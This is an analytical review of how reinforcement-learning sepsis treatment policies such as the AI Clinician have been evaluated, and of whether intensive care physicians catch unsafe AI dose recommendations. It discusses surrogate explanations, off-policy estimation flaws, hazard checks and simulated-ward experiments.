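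The newest proposal tests repair, which requires more than a correct diagnosis. Rachum and colleagues plan to give a language model that writes code a broken agent and an explanation method, then measure how much of the lost performance it can restore:

score = (repaired − broken) / (intact − broken)

If the intact agent scores 100, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the repair scores 0.75 because it recovers 45 of the 60 lost points. The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 where 0.99 was intended. The coding model will also attempt each repair under two comparison conditions, one with no explanation method and one with a plain description of the fault.

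The researchers have not yet reported results, but they predict that at least one method will lead to worse repairs than no explanation. They expect this when a method accurately reports a symptom that isn't the cause, such as by highlighting an object unrelated to the fault. The coding model will be told from the start that the agent is broken, so even this test does not cover detecting the fault.

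## A sepsis treatment policy checked against clinical knowledge

Researchers can test a game-playing agent by changing the game, but they can't try out a doubtful treatment policy on patients, so they have to judge it largely from past patients' records. This makes clinicians' knowledge an especially important check in medicine, although it is hard to tell whether the check worked. The best-known case is a policy for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

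*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which examines how clinicians respond to a policy of this kind, describes the two treatments involved, intravenous fluids to maintain the body's fluid balance and vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, to maintain blood pressure. Vasopressors act almost at once by narrowing the blood vessels and making the heart contract harder. Low blood pressure can deprive the organs of blood, but too much fluid can also harm them. Doctors have no agreed way to choose the right dose of either treatment for a given patient.

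### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy called the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They built it in four steps:

1. Cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as blood pressure, laboratory results and fluids received.
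2. Sort the steps into 750 groups of similar cases, which serve as the states.
3. Divide the doses of each drug into five levels, including zero, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out actions that doctors had taken fewer than five times in a state, and compute the action with the highest expected return.

The reward was 100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The finished policy is a table that lists one recommended action for each state.

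The researchers estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9 on 79,073 admissions from other hospitals. If we ignore discounting, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. The AI Clinician would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under their doctors.

The researchers used random forests to check whether the policy made clinical sense. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. Some forests predicted whether doctors had given a drug, and others predicted whether the AI Clinician would recommend it, in both cases regardless of the dose. The researchers then ranked the variables by their importance to these predictions and concluded that the policy's decisions "relied primarily on sensible clinical and biological parameters".

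### What the ranking measures

A forest used in this way is a surrogate, a second model that imitates the policy. Its importance scores describe how the forest predicts the policy's decisions, which may differ from how the policy makes them. For example, if a policy uses only average blood pressure, many trees could use the peak pressure of each heartbeat instead, because it rises and falls with the average. The ranking would then assign importance to a variable that the policy doesn't use.

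The surrogate may also imitate the policy poorly. If a policy recommends vasopressors 30% of the time, a model that always predicts "no" is right 70% of the time without using any variable. Even a perfect imitation would omit most of the decision, because the forest does not distinguish among the 20 of 25 actions that include some vasopressor.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a similar objection in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They imagined a "policy-X" that copies doctors when patients have few other illnesses and withdraws treatment when patients have many. For this policy, the ranking would mostly show the components of the score for other illnesses and give no clinical reason for any dose.

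In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this information about which variables lead to a decision was exactly what they wanted. But the example supports Jeter and colleagues more than it supports the reply. As with the cart that charges only when its battery is full, the ranking doesn't show whether a variable makes a decision more or less likely. It is sensible for a doctor to consider a patient's other illnesses, so a clinician who saw them at the top of the ranking would probably approve of a policy that abandons the sickest patients.

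The reply is also right that the rankings for the doctors and the AI Clinician should differ, because the forests predict different decisions. Jeter and colleagues had argued that the rankings should be practically identical, and that any differences were random artefacts of the forests. Refitting each forest several times would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

Both sides agree that the ranking doesn't explain the recommendation for an individual patient. This is a significant concession because the 2018 abstract promised "individualized and clinically interpretable treatment decisions".

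### An untreated patient and a policy of no drugs

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the AI Clinician and plotted its recommendations for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target of 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour period. The rebuilt policy recommended no treatment for much of that time.

This patient is weak evidence about the original policy. The rebuilt version used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues objected to drawing conclusions from one selected case. They also pointed out that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, so the doctors may have had a reason that the data did not show.

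The other puzzle came from the original paper. In most of the 500 models that the researchers had built, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. The likely cause is the method of estimation, weighted importance sampling, which relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Before averaging, each patient's record gets the weight

w = Π [policy's probability of the recorded action / doctors' probability of it]

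with one factor for each step. For the AI Clinician, the recommended action had a probability of 99%, and the other 24 actions shared the remaining 1%. If they shared it equally, and the doctors were as likely to take one action as another, a single departure from the policy would cut a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400. By the same logic, the estimate for a policy of no drugs comes almost entirely from patients who needed none.

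Komorowski and colleagues give this explanation themselves and say that the no-drug score cannot be compared with the others. They add that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, so its score can't come from the same bias toward healthy patients. That is a reasonable defence against the specific charge, but a high score is weaker evidence that a policy is good if the same method can also give a dangerous policy a high score.

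### Finding the records behind an estimate

Clinicians can help to check such an estimate if they know which records it depends on. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure the influence of each recorded transition, meaning a state, the treatment given, the reward and the next state. If v is the policy's estimated value and v₋ⱼ is the estimate without transition j, then

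influence of j = |v₋ⱼ − v| / |v|

Suppose the estimate is a simple average over 20 similar transitions, 19 with a reward of −0.1 and one with −1. The average is −0.145. Without the unusual transition it would be −0.1, so that transition has an influence of 0.045/0.145, or 31%. Removing any of the others changes the estimate by 1.6%. With a threshold of 5%, a clinician would have to review one record out of 20.

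In a real course of treatment, removing a transition also changes the estimates for earlier states that lead to it. Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that account for this without repeating the whole calculation for every record. Their method can also find dead ends, where an influential transition leads to a state in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy recommends. The data then can't support an estimate, whatever a clinician thinks of the record. In a cancer simulation with one such dead end, the estimated value was off by 38%.

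The researchers tried the method on intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy, which was not the AI Clinician, recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar cases. Six of the 6,863 transitions had an influence above 5%, and they discuss two of these in detail.

In one transition, which had an influence of 29%, the patient had a single very low blood pressure reading but had received no treatment. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure. An intensive care specialist concluded that the reading was a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant dip. In the other transition, the patient suddenly got worse but received fluids only at the next step. The specialist attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected both records, neither transition was influential any more.

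The specialist's explanation of the low reading is convincing because other measurements support it. The time-stamp explanation is less certain because treatment sometimes comes late. If researchers move every late treatment to where a doctor would expect it, they may erase real delays from the data. The record's influence disappeared after the correction, which shows that the estimate no longer depends on that record but doesn't confirm that the correction was right.

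The method is also better at finding odd records than a bias that many records share. If doctors generally give more drugs to sicker patients, thousands of transitions may together make the drugs look harmful, even though no single transition has much influence on the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues warn that an estimate can fail in ways their check would miss.

### Comparing predicted and actual hospital stays

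In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked for flaws of this broader kind in the AI Clinician. They replicated it from the published code and selected cases in which it recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a much better outcome than the patient had. For each case, the team, which included a physician, simulated five hospital stays under the policy and compared them with the patient's actual stay and medical notes.

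One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in the same state about 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that treatment only six times in this state, and all six patients survived. With the usual treatment, 148 patients survived and 13 died. If the true survival rate were 92% with either treatment, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is weak evidence that the recommended treatment is better.

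The policy also recommended rare actions in other states. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had taken it 6.4 times per state on average, compared with 154.5 times for the most common action. The most common action included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues stressed that doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, doctors took it 5% of the time or less.

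Another patient died of lung cancer and pneumonia, but all five simulations predicted survival. The policy mainly recommended limiting fluids and vasopressors, which was very unlikely to cure the cancer, and the model's variables did not include cancer. Two of the simulated stays also ended within four hours, which Ji and colleagues traced to how the original researchers had prepared the data. Each record stops after 20 steps, even if the patient is still in intensive care, and then jumps straight to eventual survival or death. The model doesn't track elapsed time, so it can't learn that these jumps happen only at the end of the record. It spreads them over the whole stay and predicts that too many patients will leave early.

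Komorowski and colleagues had tested their model by comparing average lengths of stay, which were 14.51 steps in simulation and 14.42 in the data. But averages can match even when individual stays differ. If every real stay lasted exactly 14 steps, a model that gave each stay a 1/14 chance of ending at each step would have the right average, yet 7% of its patients would leave after the first step.

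The most striking error concerned vasopressors, which doctors normally withdraw before a patient leaves intensive care. In 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in survival, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training data. The four-hour steps may partly explain this, because each step records only the highest dose, so a patient who needed the drug briefly looks the same as one who needed it for all four hours.

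These findings undermine the policy's estimates of how much it would help patients, though they don't show that it would have harmed them. A ranking of variables could not have revealed the errors. Clinicians could recognise them because the simulations made specific predictions about a patient's stay, such as discharge within hours of a large vasopressor dose.

### Four hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician, which several of them had helped to develop. Their rules defined four hazards, each an obvious overdose or underdose, based on clinicians' opinions and the medical literature. The table shows how often the situation for each hazard arose in the hospital records and how often doctors then made the hazardous choice. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how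 much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazardous choice | Data points where it could arise | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.9% |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and much accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

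Doctors made at least one of these choices in 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician would have done so in 20,079, about 7% fewer. It did significantly better than the doctors on every hazard except the one involving low central venous pressure. The researchers then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total.

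This is a modest improvement for a policy trained to avoid the same hazards used to test it. Doctors made the other three kinds of hazardous choice about 6,900 times. If the retrained policy made them no more often than that, at least 12,000 of its hazardous choices were failures to treat very low blood pressure, or about 41% of the cases where that hazard could arise. By the same reasoning, the original policy failed to treat at least 45% of these cases. Jeter and colleagues took their example patient from a rebuilt model, but the original evidently also left many patients with low blood pressure untreated.

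Doctors left low blood pressure untreated even more often, and not always by mistake. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a sign of better circulation, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients may have been close to death, and doctors may no longer have been trying to prolong their lives. Others, such as those with certain brain haemorrhages, may have needed high blood pressure. The researchers did not compare patients' outcomes after safe and hazardous choices, so making fewer hazardous choices is not direct evidence of better care.

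Their estimates of the policies' value are also hard to accept. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If survival still scored 100 and death −100, these estimates would imply that almost no patients die under the original policy and half die when treated by doctors. But in the hospital records used for the 2018 policy, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. The counts of hazardous choices are more useful because anyone with the data can verify them without estimating what would have happened to a patient.

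### Exact answers about a model

A computer can also check rules over whole courses of treatment. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses probabilistic model checking, which computes the exact probability of an event in a model. The model was ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark with 716 patient states, built with the AI Clinician's data-processing method. Gross trained a neural network on it and combined the verification with measures of which inputs the network used.

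The survival rate in this model ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.51% under the best. Gross's policy reached the best rate. Under it, 21.6% of patients survived without ever receiving either drug, and about 10% received the maximum dose of both at some point. At least 52.7% of patients reach a state with low blood pressure under any policy.

Gross disconnected the policy's inputs one at a time and recalculated the survival rate each time. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours mattered most. When Gross instead shuffled each input's values between states, the same input ranked first in 93.4% of states. Both tests changed the policy's own inputs, so they avoid the problem with surrogates. Gross considers the reliance on earlier fluid a hidden weakness, because the policy may be continuing or adjusting the last dose without responding to the patient's condition.

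That hypothesis is useful but could be a false alarm. Doctors also consider how much fluid a patient has just had. Each state in the benchmark always has the same 47 values, so the previous dose may also just help the network identify the state. A direct test would be to give the policy patients with the same previous dose but very different conditions and check whether its recommendations change sensibly. No clinicians took part in the study, and Gross leaves the medical interpretation to others.

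The survival rate of 87.51% is also exact only for the model, whose transition probabilities may be wrong. The benchmark may have inherited some of the problems that Ji and colleagues found in the original.

### A new reward and an old explanation

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used clinicians' writing to decide what the policy should aim for. A language model read the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital and scored each stay from 1 (a rapid death) to 5 (a good recovery). The researchers then trained a reward function to give higher returns to stays with higher scores. The basic formula for the probability that stay i is better than stay j is

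P = exp Rᵢ / (exp Rᵢ + exp Rⱼ)

where R is a stay's return. With returns of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%.

Three clinicians scored 150 summaries for comparison. Their agreement with the language model was 0.910, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.917. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died and the others are for survivors. Still, the clinicians seem to have largely agreed on how well a stay had gone, which is easier than agreeing on the best dose at each step.

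To explain the resulting policy, Tan and colleagues again fitted random forests to its decisions. Urine output, an organ failure score and the time since sepsis began were among the most important variables for both the policy and the doctors. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy is clinically plausible and relies on "meaningful physiological signals rather than spurious correlations".

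The ranking can't support the second part of that conclusion, for the same reasons as in 2018. The time since sepsis began also isn't a physiological signal, and its importance could partly reflect how the researchers divided the records. The surrogate was unnecessary for this purpose, because the policy is a neural network and the researchers could have shuffled its inputs directly, as Gross did.

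### When no dose is known to be correct

Researchers disagree even about the target for blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues use 65 mm Hg as the standard, while Komorowski and colleagues cite randomised trials in which different targets made no difference to mortality. The result of an expert check that relies on knowing the right dose would therefore often depend on which expert was asked.

Feature rankings avoid this disagreement because the same ranking could fit opposite treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient in opposite ways can still agree that blood pressure and organ failure matter, so both would accept a ranking with these at the top.

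The checks by Gottesman and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues rely on judgments that clinicians can make without agreeing on a dose. A specialist can often tell whether a blood pressure reading is believable, and few doctors would expect a patient to leave intensive care within hours of a large vasopressor dose. These checks can show that the evidence for a policy is unsound, but a policy with sound evidence could still be worse than other policies.

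Checking for the four hazards tests the policy's choices directly, but only at extremes where clinicians mostly agree. The hazards could arise in at most 16% of the data points, so the rules don't apply to most decisions. Model checking could extend these checks from single decisions to whole stays, for example by calculating how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure at some point during a stay. Clinicians would still have to decide which events to check for, and would need to trust the model of how patients respond.

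None of these methods can show which of two moderate doses is better for a patient. Komorowski and colleagues say the AI Clinician needs prospective testing before anyone uses it in care. For most of its recommendations, only such testing can show whether they help.

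## Physicians facing safe and unsafe recommendations

Even in a prospective trial, patients would depend on their doctors to stop harmful recommendations from the AI Clinician. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors do this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The team, which included several of the AI Clinician's developers, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward, showed them dose recommendations with explanations, and recorded which recommendations they would stop. This is the most direct evidence on whether experts reject bad treatment advice, although the researchers invented the advice.

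### The simulated ward

The room contained a mannequin that the physicians could examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen for the advice. An experimenter played the nurse and gave scripted answers. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, stated the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give over the next hour, and said whether they wanted a second opinion. They then saw the recommendation and answered again. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. This question was meant to separate advice they disagreed with from advice they considered dangerous.

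Each case had a safe and an unsafe recommendation. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), lists the doses, with fluid in millilitres per hour and vasopressor in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Patient | Safe fluid | Safe vasopressor | Unsafe fluid | Unsafe vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 50, pneumonia | 900 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
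| Woman of 84, urinary infection | 70 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Woman of 42, new infection after Covid pneumonia | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Man of 63, perforated colon | 236 | 0.38 | 20 | 0 |
| Woman of 33, infected heart valves | 30 | 0.02 | 278 | 0.47 |
| Man of 29, necrotising fasciitis | 0 | 0.19 | 377 | 0.02 |

The man with pneumonia had a blood pressure of 78/42 and had received fairly little fluid, so cutting his fluid to 40 ml an hour would almost have ended his treatment for shock. The woman with infected heart valves had fluid building up in her lungs, and a high dose of either treatment would have made this worse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of the same simulation, reports that doctors from the university's critical care research group agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time in a pilot.

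Each physician received safe advice for four patients, including the first, and unsafe advice for two. The researchers told them that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

### What the physicians stopped

The physicians would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for the unsafe recommendations, which includes cases where the physician let the recommendation through but asked for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice. However, the abstract compares the 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped outright. Physicians asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so counting those requests too would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%. Many of these requests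 probably had little to do with the advice, since physicians had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing it.

If 10% of a system's recommendations were unsafe and physicians reacted as they did here, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe recommendations and 261 of the 900 safe ones in every 1,000. About three quarters of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping a safe recommendation can still be reasonable, because "safe" meant only that the dose was not dangerous, and the physician may have had a better one in mind.

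Senior physicians, with at least five years in intensive care, stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior physicians stopped 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (These figures can't produce an overall rate of 83%, so at least one of the published numbers is slightly off.) Juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. Juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations, and seniors 91%.

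The only extra help the physicians could request was a second opinion, and unsafe advice increased requests from 40% to 57%. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 11 of 24 intensive care clinicians said they would also want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to check whether more fluid was likely to help. They trusted these checks more than any data the AI had.

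In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse argued against the physician's decision. If the physician wanted to stop the unsafe advice, the nurse said that the AI had seen thousands more patients, asked what the point of new technology was if nobody used it, and raised the legal risk of going against the AI. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it. The nurse used similar arguments against physicians who had accepted the unsafe advice, but none of them changed their minds.

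Advice can also change a dose without the physician accepting it fully. Festor and colleagues measure this as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Influence is 0 if the physician ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. It did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but the same influence changes the dose more when the advice is more extreme. If a physician plans to give the 84-year-old woman a vasopressor dose of 0.08 and raises it to 0.15 after seeing the unsafe recommendation of 0.75, the influence is only about 0.1 (0.07/0.67), but the dose almost doubles. In the simulation, vasopressor doses moved by 0.08 on average after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have limited the harm.

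### Comparing the dose or reading the explanation

A physician could reject unsafe advice because the dose is far from their own or because the explanation looks wrong. Only the second shows that explanations help experts catch errors. The screen in the simulation showed four explanations at once:

- Action values: a sentence on how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives, based on the difference in Q-values.
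- Predicted mortality: how the change in dose would affect the patient's short-term risk of death.
- Feature importance: the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation.
- Training examples: the three past cases that had most influenced what the system learned.

The action values account for long-term consequences, while the feature ranking applies to a single decision. The researchers made up both the advice and the explanations, so there was no policy that the explanations could describe faithfully.

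Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses and got usable data from 19 of the 38 physicians, only six of them senior. They counted fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 704 times per case when the advice was safe and 962 times when it was unsafe. The averages for the explanations were 75 and 94. The researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But fixations on the explanations also rose by about a quarter, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

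The number of fixations had no strong relationship with how much the advice influenced a physician's doses. It also did not match how useful physicians said the explanations were. They rated the training examples least useful, at 1.4 out of 4, but looked at them more than at any other explanation relative to their size on the screen. This may be because they contained a lot of text.

The experiment's design is more informative here than the gaze data. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a physician who judged by the explanations alone would have stopped both equally often. The gap between 83% and 29% must come from the doses, perhaps in combination with the explanations. Physicians had also just chosen their own doses, which they could easily compare with the advice. Among physicians with gaze data, final vasopressor doses differed from the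 advice by 0.04 on average when it was safe and by 0.30 when it was unsafe. The differences for fluid were about the same (171 and 155 ml an hour), so physicians probably objected to the vasopressor dose in most cases.

Physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that the physicians were trying to work out what was wrong with the unsafe advice. The physicians may not have needed to look again, because they had examined the patient only minutes earlier.

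The simulation therefore can't show whether an explanation that revealed a flaw would have helped. To test this, Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

### What an explanation adds to a recommendation

An earlier experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), did compare advice with and without an explanation. The researchers showed 86 intensive care doctors real patients' records on a computer and asked them to choose doses for the next hour. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician itself. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, and the researchers measured how far each type of information shifted the doses from those chosen by doctors who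 saw only the record.

| Extra information | Shift in fluid (ml/h) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses for similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The explanation had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommendation. Doctors spent about the same time on each patient with an explanation (83 seconds) as without one (79 seconds). Doctors who said the explanations were useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than doctors who did not find them useful. Ratings of usefulness were low, at 2.22 out of 5 for doctors in training and 1.97 for senior doctors.

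An explanation could still help doctors catch errors without changing the average shift. If it made them follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, the two effects could cancel out. The experiment couldn't detect this because nobody knows the right doses for these patients.

The explanation was also a poor account of why the AI Clinician chose a dose. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to a state, a group of similar cases, which determines the dose. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the state's average. A measurement could be listed just because almost all patients have a similar value. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible, but they may have found a fault only in the list and not in the policy.

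The clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also liked explanations but did not follow the AI more often because of them. They saw recommendations from a rebuilt AI Clinician for four cases, chosen because its advice differed from what doctors usually did. Compared with a plain recommendation, a chart of important measurements raised their ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Half of them accepted some parts of recommendations and rejected others, for example by giving the fluid but delaying the vasopressor.

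The clearest example in these studies of an expert rejecting advice because of its explanation is a clinician who asked why low blood urea nitrogen would be a reason to give fluids and not vasopressors. The chart didn't address this question because it only explained why the patient belonged to a particular state. The right treatment wasn't known, so it's also unclear whether the clinician caught an error or turned down good advice.

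### Scripted errors and a system's own errors

The researchers wrote the unsafe doses in the simulation themselves, rather than using a policy's mistakes. They made the doses extreme and accept that this may exaggerate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice in practice. The AI Clinician's doubtful recommendations can be less obvious. For example, a busy doctor might let through the aggressive treatment it recommended for the patient recovering from heart surgery. A tendency to keep patients on a drug for too long would show only over many decisions, but physicians in the simulation made decisions about only one hour for each patient.

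Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested physicians on advice with unscripted errors. They first evaluated an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 patients with sepsis. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas they would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

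These physicians corrected much of the bad advice but still chose the optimal treatment in less than 60% of decisions. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did so only 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think the simple recommendations probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. If so, physicians can make better decisions by comparing their own plan with a definite proposal, even a poor one.

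The results may be much worse with other participants and less obvious errors. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, mostly nurses, accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations.

### Three HIV researchers and PolicyExplainer

Many studies of explanations ask experts only for their opinions. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) asked only for experts' opinions of PolicyExplainer, a program that explains why a policy takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes a given action. The program fits a decision tree to the policy and displays the conditions that lead to each action. To explain why the policy doesn't take another action, it finds the most similar state in which the policy would take that action and shows the conditions for both actions.

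One of its policies chose among four drug treatments for simulated HIV patients, based on six measurements, including the numbers of infected immune cells and free virus particles. The tree matched at least 99% of the policy's choices, but only in the 568 states that the researchers selected from a continuous range.

Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines tried the program in sessions over several weeks, while someone who knew the program operated it for them. They found it easy to understand, and two said that the questions helped them consider other possibilities. One noticed clusters of similar patients who received the same drugs and took this as a sign of what the agent had learned, although a policy that never gave anyone drugs would also treat similar patients alike.

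Mishra and colleagues conclude that the experts found the explanations sensible and informative. But the study included no planted errors and did not measure whether the experts could tell good recommendations from bad ones. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence than the physicians' performance in the simulation, where 17% of unsafe recommendations got through. The experts may have checked the explanations carefully or just liked how clear they were, and their comments don't show which. People may also be reluctant to criticise a program in front of someone demonstrating it. The experts' feedback was more useful for improving the program than for evaluating the explanations. For example, one expert suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values, and another suggested letting physicians' responses change the policy.

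### When better advice looks wrong

Reinforcement learning is attractive in medicine partly because a policy might find better treatments than doctors use now. Festor and colleagues point out that such a policy would sometimes recommend something doctors would not ordinarily do, possibly without an explanation. They call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations that differ sharply from a doctor's plans, and 80 are harmful while 20 are better than the plans. A doctor who stops all of them prevents 80 harmful treatments but loses 20 improvements. With a better policy, the numbers might be reversed, and the same habit would block 80 improvements to prevent 20 harmful treatments. The doctor would see 100 strange recommendations in both cases. The simulation included no advice designed to be unusual but better, so physicians may reject such advice more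 often than the 29% rate at which they stopped safe recommendations.

Something similar may have happened in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. Sepsis guidelines recommend fluids first and then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, and eight of the 24 clinicians expected the AI to follow them. One objected to a recommendation for vasopressors because "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Yet there is some evidence that giving vasopressors early can help, and nobody knows which treatment would have been better for that patient.

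An explanation could help by giving the doctor a reason to depart from their plan. But in discussing the prescribing experiment, Nagendran and colleagues note that AI can find patterns doctors don't notice, and that an explanation based on such a pattern may seem implausible to doctors for that reason. Making explanations match what doctors expect would make them more persuasive, but it could hide the reason the advice was better.

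Evidence from patients' outcomes doesn't depend on whether the advice seems plausible. When asked what would matter for their use of an AI system, doctors in the prescribing experiment rated randomised trials at 3.33 out of 5 and observational evidence at 3.01. A trial could show that patients do better on average when their doctors receive a policy's advice, but not whether a particular strange recommendation was an exception. Patients would still need doctors who stop dangerous doses.
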